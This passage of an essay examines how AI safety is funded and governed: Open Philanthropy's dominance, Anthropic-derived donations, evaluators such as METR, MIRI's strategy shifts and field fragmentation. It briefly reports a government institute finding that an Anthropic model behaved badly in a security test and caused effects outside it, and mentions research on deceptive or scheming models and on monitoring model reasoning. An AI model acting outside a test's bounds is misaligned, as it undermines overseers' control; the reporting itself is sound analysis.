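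This is the clearest case of a safety funder paying for a say in a developer's governance. Formally, the funder got more than co-management, because OpenAI's board could decide the organisation's purpose. But Karnofsky left the board in 2021, and when the remaining directors tried to use their power two years later, they lost. Because the grant was for general support, OpenAI could also spend it on capabilities research.

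A funder as large as Open Philanthropy can decide which lines of research survive without giving anyone orders. That still isn't Jacobinism, because AI safety never had an assembly that awarded grants, and Open Philanthropy didn't claim to carry out the community's wishes.

Open Philanthropy also asked for competitors, which the Bolsheviks never did. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* quotes an October 2025 post in which the funder conceded that it held "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" and urged others to "correct our blind spots".

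A month later Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving and reorganised itself into funds that other donors can join. Its website invites people who want to give more than $250,000 a year. This could bring in many new donors but little new judgement, since the same staff would still choose the recipients. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in July 2026 that it might grow a lot but he did not expect it to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role".

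The known safeguards mostly address individual conflicts of interest. Open Philanthropy required employees who investigate grants to disclose relatives, partners, close friends, former employers and mentors who might benefit, and to update the list at least once a year. This rule can catch someone funding a friend, but it can't correct an outlook that the whole staff shares. The donors also had a conflict, because Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Pollard reports that a spokesperson told The New York Times that Moskovitz and Tuna had moved their stake into an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally. Uninvolved observers are hard to find too. Even Transformer, a news outlet that covers AI, discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

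### The FTX collapse and the growth of government money

AI safety research had a second large donor for a few months in 2022. FTX's Future Fund made $18.7 million in identifiable AI safety grants between February and August, and one estimate of its total is about $32 million. The money stopped when FTX collapsed that November.

FTX's collapse did more damage to groups that had no other funder. Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI models safely even if they are trying to deceive their developers, received $6.6 million from FTX, but it also received $25.4 million from Open Philanthropy between 2021 and 2023. The collapse left many people in the field wary of relying on one donor, though it also left Open Philanthropy more dominant than before.

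The genealogy lists about $764 million in itemised grants since 2005. Government programmes gave roughly $339 million of this, nearly all since 2023. The largest government funders are two British bodies, the AI Security Institute with about $159 million and the research agency ARIA with $74 million. Canada, Australia, the United States and the European Union supplied most of the remaining government money. Open Philanthropy's itemised grants over the same period come to about $177 million.

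Some of the money counted as grants never reaches an independent group. The British figure includes £100 million that the government put into its own institute, which spends much of its budget on staff. The compiler also searched recent years more thoroughly than early ones. Even if the figures are discounted generously for both problems, no single donor now has the position that Open Philanthropy had in 2017.

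### What Anthropic's founders and employees have promised

Anthropic could soon produce a more dominant source of funding than any of these. Its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares. In February 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in a funding round, Transformer estimated the pledge at $37.8 billion, or about $5.4 billion each. Less than two weeks after the round, Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of their shares, though buyers reportedly struggled to find willing sellers.

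Anthropic was worth $965 billion by June, according to *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits* (Gamboa, 2026). It listed in November at about $1.5 trillion. The pledge has roughly tripled in value since February and is now one of several promises. The figures below come from *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026).

| Source of money | Estimated value | Share price assumed | When it could be given |
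|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge | $112 billion | $83 | Most shares locked for up to a year after the listing |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | $87.64 | No timetable announced |
| Shares pledged by employees | $23 billion | About $95 | Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's match for those shares | $53 billion | About $95 | Depends on employees' gifts |

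About half of Anthropic's employees take part in the matching scheme. The company adds three shares for each share pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each share pledged by newer employees.

Hardly any of this has reached a charity yet, and some of it may never. Anthropic describes the founders' pledges in its listing documents as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Employees can also put shares into donor-advised funds, charitable accounts with no deadline for paying the money out. By Canelakes's figures, the combined value of the last three rows of the table fell by about $12 billion between the first day of trading, a Thursday, and the following Monday.

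The Public Benefit Fund differs from the rest because Anthropic will control it. *Investing in the public benefit* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the fund as a company wholly owned by Anthropic that might make large donations to nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly. Its main example of such a group is workers who lose out because of AI. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's Anthropic shares for lobbying or political donations. An evaluator that received a grant from the fund would be taking money from the company it evaluates, whereas an employee's gift is at least that person's own decision.

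Nobody knows how much of the money will go to AI safety. Many donors in these circles prefer global health or animal welfare. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell, which recommends health charities, to $1 billion. But AI safety is a small enough field that even a tiny share would matter. One per cent of the February estimate is $378 million, more than the roughly $335 million in itemised grants that the genealogy records from 2024 to mid-2026. One per cent of the November figure is $1.12 billion, more than everything the genealogy records since 2005.

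The timing matters as much as the total. If the founders gave that $1.12 billion evenly over ten years, it would come to $112 million a year. Recorded grants have been running at about $134 million a year, so the founders would then be providing

$$\frac{112}{112+134}\approx 46\%$$

of the field's money, assuming nobody else gave more or less. Spread over thirty years, the same sum would provide about 22%. If AI develops as fast as many of these donors expect, they have good reason to give sooner.

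### How donors could favour agreeable organisations

According to an argument that circulated among effective altruists in March 2026, some of them joined AI companies because the movement had decided that AI safety was one of the world's most important problems. The companies became enormously valuable, which made these employees rich. Their donations might now go, through advisers and funds that the movement built, to the organisations that check on the companies.

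This can distort the field even if employees intend no harm. Someone who works at Anthropic probably thinks the company is good for the world. She will naturally admire an evaluation that improves its safety policy, or research that makes its models more reliable. She is less likely to give to a group that thinks Anthropic should stop. If thousands of colleagues make similar choices, the organisations they agree with will grow and the others won't, even if nobody tells a charity what to say.

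According to this argument, the harm is that evaluators become less able to reach conclusions their funders would dislike. If a drug company funds the institute that evaluates its drugs, the institute has a problem even if the drugs are good and its scientists are honest, because finding that a drug doesn't work could put its funding at risk. Effective altruism's usual practice of measuring results is also a weak safeguard in AI safety. A charity that distributes malaria nets can count deaths and discover that it was wrong, but nobody can count catastrophes that haven't happened. Donors therefore rely on expert opinion, and many of the experts work at AI companies or at groups that the same donors fund.

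Transformer quotes Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, as saying that the company's employees could be "a major source of donations" for nonprofits that might review its safety claims. Anthropic's scaling policy bars reviewers who have a financial interest in the company, but that does not settle whether a nonprofit has such an interest when Anthropic's staff fund a large part of its budget.

When Anthropic's employees pay for AI safety research, they are funding research on their own industry. The usual objection to calling this capture is that communities always fund what they believe in, and nobody calls it capture when environmentalists give to environmental groups. The comparison fails because environmentalists don't usually own the power stations that those groups study.

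A better objection is that Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees disagree with one another, and some dislike the company's decisions enough to fund its critics. The argument's author accepted this but replied that the bias requires only that enough of them agree. Someone else pointed out that employees' views start converging before they are hired, because people who think building frontier models is wrong mostly don't apply to Anthropic. This self-selection probably matters more than any change of mind after they join.

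Others think the worry is exaggerated. One reader of the Transformer article agreed that donations to Anthropic's overseers were a serious question but thought its other worries about people giving billions to charity were contrived. That objection is fair for donations that buy malaria nets, since a net works equally well whoever paid for it.

Boggs's categories only partly fit this process. It is not Jacobinism, because no central body takes decisions away from anyone. It could end like corporativism, with few organisations left to contest the industry's direction. But the critical organisations could shrink without any organisation changing its demands, so someone who followed each one separately would find no drift.

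### Testing the argument

The author made three predictions for the five years to 2031:

1. Money derived from Anthropic shares will make up a dominant share of funding for AI safety nonprofits, meaning more than about 40%.
2. Organisations that have recommended binding limits on frontier AI will see their funding grow more slowly than the field's average.
3. METR's budget will grow more slowly than the budgets of evaluators closer to Anthropic, unless METR secures substantial money from governments or other sources outside the industry.

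The author would admit to having been wrong if, by then, more than half the money came from outside the industry and the organisations' findings had led to binding constraints on Anthropic.

The tests need some repair, though few critics of a movement say what would change their minds. The first measures how concentrated the money is, but money could become concentrated without any bias in who receives it. The thresholds also overlap. If Anthropic money reached 45% and all the rest came from outside the industry, the first prediction would be right, but half of the condition for being wrong would also be met. The third prediction can hardly fail, because METR takes no money from AI companies or their employees and already meets the exception, which would therefore explain any fast growth in its budget.

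The second prediction is the useful one, but groups that call for binding limits might also grow slowly because they spend money badly, or because American tax law restricts how much charities can lobby. Pause campaigners already accuse Coefficient Giving of turning them down to serve Anthropic's interests, and a funder can always reply that it thought the application was weak. A fairer test would compare similar organisations before and after the Anthropic money arrives in 2027. If critical groups grew at the average rate until then and fell behind afterwards, the change in donors would be the most likely cause.

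Some of the money could also have the opposite effect. Anthropic's employees have given to politicians who want AI regulation, and the company has funded a group that campaigns for it. A donor bloc that supports laws binding its own employer doesn't fit the argument, though it may still prefer laws its employer finds acceptable.

Outsiders are already questioning this funding, before the results are known. In September, Crozier (2026) wrote in the Washington Examiner article *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* that organisations warning about AI had backing from Anthropic's allies. An organisation that takes this money may lose some credibility even if its conclusions don't change. Bella DeVaan, who studies the giving of the very rich at the Institute for Policy Studies, made a broader complaint, telling Gamboa that AI companies "can't be responsible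 for their own regulation", or for deciding what their altruism should consist of.

### Evaluators' rules on developers' money

The evaluators differ considerably in whose money they accept. METR has the strictest published rule. It has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it now refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers. Its supporters include the Audacious Project, several foundations, individual donors and the UK's AI Security Institute, and it has a small contract with the European Union's AI Office.

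METR used to be less strict about donations. In an earlier appeal for funds, its founder, Beth Barnes, wrote that it was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as these excluded senior decision-makers and made up less than half of its budget. In March 2026, METR told Transformer that it refused money from AI companies, their executives and people it worked with directly on major decisions about risk, and that in practice it was usually stricter. The current rule covers all employees of frontier AI companies. METR tightened it just as those employees were becoming rich, so it must have given up some donations. METR said in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that each of its main areas of work could use around $5 million in 2026, which a single Anthropic founder could now easily give.

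The rule may have a gap. METR accepts money from pooled funds, including one run by Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors and is likely to attract gifts from Anthropic's staff. If an employee gives to such a fund and its managers then choose METR, it is arguable whether the employee directed the money there. METR also uses large amounts of free computing from the developers it tests. It discloses this, but the computing would be expensive to replace.

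Epoch AI, which measures trends in AI and runs benchmarks, takes a looser approach. Most of its income comes from grants and donations, but Epoch AI's *Support us* says it also has contracts with large AI companies such as Google and with government agencies. Epoch worked with OpenAI to create FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing models. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems. Many of the mathematicians who wrote them didn't know this until December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score. Epoch later admitted that it should have been more open. Nothing suggests that the arrangement made the score false, but people had to take OpenAI's word that it had not trained on the problems.

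FAR AI is a research nonprofit that also tests models, and the Center for AI Safety combines research with advocacy. Neither had a published policy on donations from employees of frontier AI companies when Transformer checked in March 2026. They may have turned down such donations privately, but without a published policy, readers of their work can't know which donations the organizations would refuse.

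Paying for an inspection can compromise it when the payer is able to withdraw the money. German employers must cover the costs of their works councils, and the law doesn't let them stop when a council becomes a nuisance. Anthropic seems to accept that this matters. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic would pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, though Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is so large that losing the fee would hardly hurt it, which makes it safer in one respect than a small nonprofit, but it also earns money by helping its clients use Claude.

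### METR inside Anthropic

An evaluator that refuses a company's money still depends on the company for access. METR's first tests of GPT-4 and Claude were informal pilots under confidentiality agreements. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* warned against calling these tests audits, because METR had neither the right nor the duty to share its findings outside the companies.

METR now has much better terms. In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, and in October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work with this access. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess, and it wants them to understand its systems as well as it does.

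The first results appeared on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR published this unwelcome finding when Anthropic was two weeks away from listing its shares.

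According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was free to give its overall conclusions, report that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but can't check the reasoning.

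Before the arrangement began, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was not a meaningful check because it lacked independence, staff and authority. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges compares this with financial auditing, where having lived with or dated the people being audited would normally count as a conflict of interest.

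The independence objection is reasonable, but the November review is evidence against its strongest form, since METR's friendships didn't stop it from disagreeing with Anthropic in public. Those friendships may still have affected the review's tone or which questions METR thought to ask, which is much harder to detect. METR's website lists about two dozen technical employees, who also study other companies. That is enough people to check the argument in a risk report but too few to monitor a company of 5,300.

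The objection about authority is the most serious. A bank can't dismiss the government supervisors who work in its offices, but Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. METR can't delay a model's release. Its only sanction is to publish its findings, which is powerful as long as people trust METR and Anthropic cares what they think.

This is co-management in nearly Boggs's sense, because METR has a say in how Anthropic assesses danger but not in whether the company builds the next model. It isn't a decline, however. METR's stated mission is to discover and publish evidence about what AI systems can do and how dangerous they are, and it never campaigned to decide what companies build. Since its first pilots, it has gained access and the right to publish while accepting less money from the industry. By the corporativism test, METR would be in decline if it began softening its conclusions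 to keep its desks at Anthropic, and the redactions would make that hard for outsiders to see.

### The British and American institutes

Government institutes don't need donors, so they should be the strongest check. The UK founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the United States announced its own at the same time. Both governments dropped "safety" from the names in 2025. The British institute became the AI Security Institute in February, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June.

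The British government said the institute would concentrate on threats such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons and serious crime, and would not work on bias or free speech. The same day, it announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using AI in public services. For the AI safety community, the change was smaller than the new name suggests, since severe harms had always been the institute's main subject. The institute also continued to fund alignment research. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, became its chief scientist.

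The American change went further. The Commerce Department made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in government for testing and voluntary standards. It also told CAISI to study national security risks, assess the AI systems of foreign rivals, and resist what it considered burdensome foreign regulation of American companies. The last job makes CAISI partly an advocate for the firms it tests. But an elected government assigned that job openly. The people who worked there didn't trade their original aims for influence, so the change wasn't corporativism.

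Both institutes started out relying on developers' goodwill, because neither had the legal power to demand access to a model. Companies agreed at a summit in Britain in November 2023 to let governments test their models before release, but several had still not done so the following spring. The American institute signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. Government money isn't always separate from industry money. Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic were among the backers of the British institute's Alignment Project, a grant programme launched in 2025.

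The British institute has nevertheless published findings unwelcome to a developer. In October 2026 it released a critical report on an Anthropic model that had behaved badly during one of the institute's own security tests and caused effects outside the test. Anthropic accepted that the conduct was serious. The institute had some reason to be frank, since people would also want to know how its own test had gone wrong. But a captured evaluator could have blamed the test's set-up without criticizing the model.

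Publishing findings is still far from having the power to stop a developer. OpenAI staggered the release of GPT-5.6 in June 2026 because the US government had asked it to. No charitable funder or independent evaluator has ever obtained a comparable concession from a frontier developer, and neither Open Philanthropy's $30 million nor METR's desks at Anthropic came with the power to demand one.

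## MIRI and the independent research groups

Researchers outside the AI companies have no company managers to overrule them, and many don't need a company's permission to do their work. Their more likely problem is spontaneism, the pattern Boggs saw in Turin, in which groups with a common goal each look after themselves.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the oldest of these groups, and it has changed course several times.

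### MIRI's research on idealised agents

MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, tells its history in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that a more intelligent being would be more moral. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 (other accounts say 2005) MIRI turned to the alignment problem. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly built communities of people interested in existential risk and better reasoning. In 2013 it began a research programme called agent foundations.

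MIRI's programme tried to work out mathematically what it means for an agent to reason and choose well, before anyone built a powerful one. The standard model treats an agent like someone playing a video game, who receives observations and takes actions but stays separate from the game. A real AI runs on a computer inside the world it reasons about, so people can copy it, change it or predict its actions, and it can't hold a complete model of that world.

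MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) highlights two pieces of work on these difficulties. One is Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, which don't assume a fixed boundary between agent and environment. A frame has a set $A$ of options for the agent, a set $E$ of ways the environment could be, and a rule $A \times E \to W$ that gives the world resulting from each pair. The same world can be split into agent and environment in many ways, and the theory describes how the splits relate, for example when one agent is part of another.

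Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, deals with reasoning from an incomplete model of the world. An ordinary Bayesian reasoner starts with a list of hypotheses and shifts its belief towards those that predict well, which can go badly wrong if the truth isn't on the list. An infra-Bayesian reasoner can use hypotheses that describe only part of how the world behaves. It then picks the action with the best worst case across everything those hypotheses leave open.

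According to MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), its senior staff had by then come to think that human-level general AI was probably closer than they had believed, partly because AI research was attracting more money and excitement. They put most of their effort into a new, largely secret programme that involved more engineering. Its aim was to find a way to build AI without the machine learning methods everyone else was using, so that people could understand how the AI thought.

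In December 2020 Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote that this programme had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He didn't know whether to blame the theory, their execution or the difficulty of the subject, but he thought they were moving too slowly given how soon powerful AI might arrive.

Soares was writing off only the 2017 programme. MIRI's work on agent foundations, the mathematics of idealised agents, continued on a smaller scale during that programme and after it. This work became marginal at MIRI later, when the institute lost hope that any technical research would be finished in time.

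Opinions differ on whether agent foundations was worth doing. Two of the 17 specialists interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* in 2023 and early 2024 thought MIRI had relied too heavily on idealised models. Evan Hubinger, who had worked at MIRI, defended the approach, arguing that nobody then had capable general-purpose models to experiment on, though he thought the best work was now empirical. No current MIRI staff took part in the interviews. In the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, an employee called agent foundations "a slam dunk at the time" and said a later research push had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing.

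### Drift or a change of means

MIRI changed its strategy in 2023 and announced the change in January 2024. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explains that the staff had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt frontier AI development "for a very long time". GPT-4 had impressed them, and the public had taken the risk of extinction more seriously than they expected. When Bourgon attended a US Senate forum on AI in 2023, the majority leader opened it by asking everyone how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was.

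Bourgon thought the new plan, policy work, was very unlikely to save humanity, but more likely to than any other plan he knew of. By May, MIRI (2024) was putting policy, communications and research on governance ahead of technical alignment research. At the end of 2025 it had about seven people working on communications and a team drafting an international agreement, but supported only a small amount of technical alignment research.

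One staff member dissented in a footnote to the strategy update, arguing that research was still what MIRI did best. They thought technical arguments aimed at regulators and companies' decision-makers would achieve more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. An outside commenter predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence but would put people off technical research.

Bourgon says that MIRI's goal has always been for the long-term future to go well. This goal is almost useless as a baseline because nearly any activity could count as faithful to it. The community's aim of keeping safety ahead of capability is a better baseline. Halting capabilities research would serve that aim, so by this measure MIRI changed its methods but not its aim.

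MIRI also seems to have made the change in good faith. Two years before ChatGPT made AI risk a popular subject, it admitted that its main research programme had failed. There is no sign that it changed course for money. Its spending stayed between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2024. When it held its first fundraiser in six years, in 2025, it didn't know how many past donors would fund the new work. But the change brought Yudkowsky and Soares a much larger audience.

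Outsiders only partly agreed. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent AI scientists to warn of extinction, founded LawZero in 2025 to do technical research on safer AI, which suggests he hadn't given up on such research. Clara Collier, reviewing Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, objected that MIRI's central argument had hardly changed since 2008, although AI now works completely differently. The MIRI employee replied that the argument had never depended on how AI was built. If Collier is right, MIRI changed its strategy in response to evidence but kept the premise behind it.

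Either way, this was close to the opposite of spontaneism. After years of its own largely secret research, the group decided that the problem needed one rule for everyone, and it went into politics to get it.

### Many small groups

Meanwhile, the field around MIRI was dividing. The 2026 genealogy records 24 new organisations in 2024, the most in any year, and seven in 2025. Many have one to five people and a single speciality. Several work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Others test models for security weaknesses, and one, Geodesic, studies how to monitor a model's written reasoning.

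The genealogy lists 31 foundings and eight closures or changes of direction between 2024 and mid-2026, though its fuller coverage of recent years probably exaggerates the increase. Not all the closures were due to weakness inside the field. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Nick Bostrom founded in 2005, closed in 2024 after its university faculty had spent several years blocking it from hiring and raising money.

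Some of the new groups are businesses. Goodfire, an interpretability company, has raised $50 million, and Gray Swan, which works on AI security, has raised $40 million. They have commercial reasons to stay separate that have nothing to do with distrust of organisation.

The case for calling this fragmentation is that every small group has to raise its own money and find its own staff, and nobody checks whether the whole field is covering what it needs to. The case for calling it diversification is that nobody knows which approach will work. Suppose each approach has a 5% chance of solving the problem and the chances are independent. The chance that at least one of ten succeeds is

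$$1-0.95^{10}\approx 40\%.$$

If all ten groups worked on a single approach, they would have to raise its chance from 5% to more than 40% to do better.

The calculation depends heavily on the approaches being independent. If all ten assume that dangerous AI will resemble today's language models, they could all fail together. Steven Byrnes's research starts from a different assumption. In *My AGI safety research* (2026), he says he is still working on the threat he was blogging about as a hobby in 2019. He thinks human intelligence comes largely from a learning algorithm centred on the brain's cortex, which is different from language models and more powerful. If he is right, much of the field is preparing for the wrong kind of system. Keeping to his own project for seven years could look like factory egoism, but it also gives the field some protection if the other researchers are wrong.

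The number of groups is a poor guide to the diversity of their research, because many groups may follow the same funder's taste. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes research as concentrated on a few subjects, with interpretability the main example. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in one branch of interpretability "misguided" and attributed the surge to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, four of the 17 specialists complained that people in the field defer too much to a few leading thinkers.

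Working in separate groups is also a problem if the solution needs parts that fit together. A test for deception is of limited use without a way to correct the deception and a rule that makes companies apply both. Some groups think about how their work fits with other people's. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), whose leaders include cryptographers, wants to define safety properties precisely and design systems that guarantee them. It describes this as a complement to testing and interpretability, although it also says it is shifting the field away from patching failures after the fact. MIRI helped set up a shared workspace for other organisations, including Redwood Research, and often referred applicants who didn't suit its own unusual research to Redwood.

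Turin's factories needed each other in a way that research groups usually don't, because a general strike fails if most people stay at work. A research field can succeed because one group was right, so the comparison with Turin is weak for choosing research topics. It is stronger for anything that needs many people, such as getting a law passed or jointly refusing to do certain work.

### The gap between AI safety and AI ethics

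The best quantitative evidence of division concerns AI safety and the neighbouring field of AI ethics, which concentrates on present harms such as biased or unaccountable systems. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. They then used a language model to remove irrelevant papers. Only 9.5% of the remaining 6,442 papers contained keywords from both lists. They then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

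They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. But 51% of the authors on the map had a mixed record, and the headline figure seems to have no place for them. The study also reports that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety researchers, and 68.2% of ethics researchers' were with their own side. For every 100 links between the fields, those percentages imply about 277 links within safety and 214 within ethics, and

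$$\frac{277+214}{277+214+100}\approx 83.1\%.$$

The numbers fit exactly if every link joins two safety researchers, two ethics researchers, or one of each. Roytburg and Miller therefore probably left out the mixed authors or assigned each to a side. On the same numbers, people who chose co-authors without regard to field would have stayed on their own side about half the time. The separation is real, but many people in the study don't fit neatly on either side.

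The abstract also states that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, but the detailed results in the published version by Roytburg and Miller are about authors, not papers. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest co-authorship chains from a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%, because a few well-connected people lie on most of the short routes through almost any network. The 88.1% figure is therefore weak evidence that the connection between the fields is unusually fragile.

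Their measure of distance is better evidence. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were connected, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled.

None of this shows that AI safety is divided internally. The study also leaves out preprints and forum posts, where the independent groups publish much of their work. In Boggs's terms, the study is more relevant to Turin's failure to win over the rest of Italy than to how Turin's factories treated one another.

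The comparison has some force on that point. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, eight of the 17 specialists thought the field was too insular, and two of them blamed its dismissive attitude to AI ethics. Adam Gleave, the founder of FAR AI, pointed out that AI safety and AI ethics researchers both want more testing of AI systems and independent audits. They could have campaigned for these together without agreeing about the risk of extinction.

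They also disagree about substance, which counts against spontaneism. Many ethics researchers think that talk of extinction diverts money and attention from people AI is harming now. Some engineers reply that calls for justice are hard to turn into changes to a model. Roytburg and Miller believe the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual, but a map of co-authors can't show why two people never wrote a paper together.

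### Forums instead of journals

Much of the independent groups' work appears on LessWrong and on a more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum. According to Transformer, the forums appeal to researchers because even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, says that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Forum posts are also free to read and can get detailed replies quickly.

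These groups also keep outsiders at a distance. To join the Alignment Forum, a researcher must earn "significant trust" from existing members, and working on alignment professionally isn't enough. Academics who study language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability ignore mainstream conferences and then rediscover existing methods. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was recruiting for a new team, said it was much easier to take on someone he already knew than to vet a stranger.

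In 2023 David Krueger, an AI professor, listed the reasons researchers outside universities had given him for not publishing in the usual places. One was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me," which is about as close to factory egoism as anything in the record. The other, more ordinary reasons were that they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and that they were too busy and nobody wanted to.

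A small group of researchers can also mislead itself. Transformer quotes a paper that compares research on "scheming", in which an AI pursues hidden aims, with attempts fifty years ago to teach apes language. The paper warns that a small, close-knit group who already expect AI to go rogue may read too much into ambiguous behaviour. It treats the danger as serious and calls for better evidence of it.

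Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, looked for independent checking in ten alignment papers. None cited a replication, outside audit or external test of its central claim, although nine discussed their own limitations properly. With so few papers, the true rate of checking could be as high as 28%. Navaie coded all the papers himself and had no comparison group from the rest of machine learning, so the pilot can't show that alignment research is worse than other machine learning research or that the forums are to blame.

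MIRI went further and kept most of its research private by default. *Big Picture AI Safety* includes an interview with Ajeya Cotra, who thought MIRI was too secretive, and also records the argument that secret work is likely to be poor because so few people can criticise it. MIRI's main reason for secrecy was to avoid helping others build dangerous AI sooner. So although the secrecy looks like each factory guarding its own gates, it came from concern for everyone's safety, even if it did the field more harm than good.

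The forums also gave the field a common place to argue, which Turin's councils lacked. A researcher in Berkeley can learn what one in London is working on and reply with objections within a day. The field's publishing habits seem to have isolated it from outsiders more than they divided it internally.

### Attitudes to politics

LessWrong's history includes some of the distrust of politics that Boggs associated with spontaneism. In a 2007 essay, "Politics is the Mind-Killer", Yudkowsky warned that politics makes people reason badly, and advised against using current political disputes as examples when another example would do. He didn't tell readers to avoid politics altogether, but the essay's title became a slogan on the site.

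Three of the specialists in *Big Picture AI Safety* thought the field had underestimated public opinion and policy. MIRI is a good test of whether distaste was the reason. Bourgon says that MIRI put more hope in technical solutions until recently because an international agreement would so obviously be difficult to get and enforce. MIRI based that choice on the odds of success rather than on distaste, and reversed it when the odds seemed to change.

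Reluctance to criticise AI companies is closer to corporativism than to spontaneism when people stay quiet to keep on good terms with them. Turin's councils had no such wish to please Fiat. Three of the specialists thought the field was too close to the companies. Daniel Filan, another interviewee, said that if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong", though he accepted that some people need to work from the inside. Richard Ngo gave an example of the reluctance when he admitted that he once voted down a post critical of the field's attitude to AI companies.

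Some people in the field avoid politics because they fear doing it badly. In a talk to effective altruists in Boston shortly before the 2024 American election, a speaker called for more "sociopolitical thinking", meaning thought about the large forces that shape governments and societies. The speaker used environmentalism as a warning, arguing that it had made climate change worse by blocking nuclear power. AI safety could do similar damage, for example by supporting rules that concentrate control over AI in a few hands.

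The talk also predicted a split. People who fear that AI will let small groups cause mass destruction tend to want central control, while people who fear concentrated power want the technology spread widely. Both camps have political positions, so their failure to agree wouldn't be spontaneism.

Any earlier aversion has weakened. In September 2026, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) marked the first anniversary of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their campaign's central book, with a post on LessWrong's front page. They gave away 1,000 copies and told readers that "we need all hands on deck". Readers' votes gave the post a score of 526.

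In Boggs's spontaneist pattern, a movement's energy also runs out, but there is little sign of that in AI safety. Applications to MATS, a programme that trains new alignment researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer.

The strongest remaining resemblance to Turin is that nobody can decide for the whole field. It has forums, funders and shared offices, but no body whose decisions the groups have agreed to accept. When *Big Picture AI Safety* asked about the field's mistakes, three specialists named the campaign for a pause in AI development, while another supported a pause. A central body could have picked a side, but the losing groups would still have disagreed and could have carried on alone.

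## The campaigns to pause AI development

Campaigners for a pause in AI development want governments to decide for everyone, because nobody inside the field can. They have chapters, marches, hunger strikes and expulsions, so they resemble the movements Boggs wrote about more closely than the researchers do. If any part of AI safety suffers from spontaneism, it should be easiest to see in their campaigns.

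### PauseAI, Stop AI and ControlAI

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023. Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute had published the open letter that inspired its name. According to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026), the institute is now PauseAI's largest single funder. PauseAI wants to halt work on dangerous frontier models. It has many local chapters and forbids its members to break the law. PauseAI US is a separate organisation led by Holly Elmore, who trained as an evolutionary biologist. She says the campaign vets its volunteers and keeps tight control of its message.

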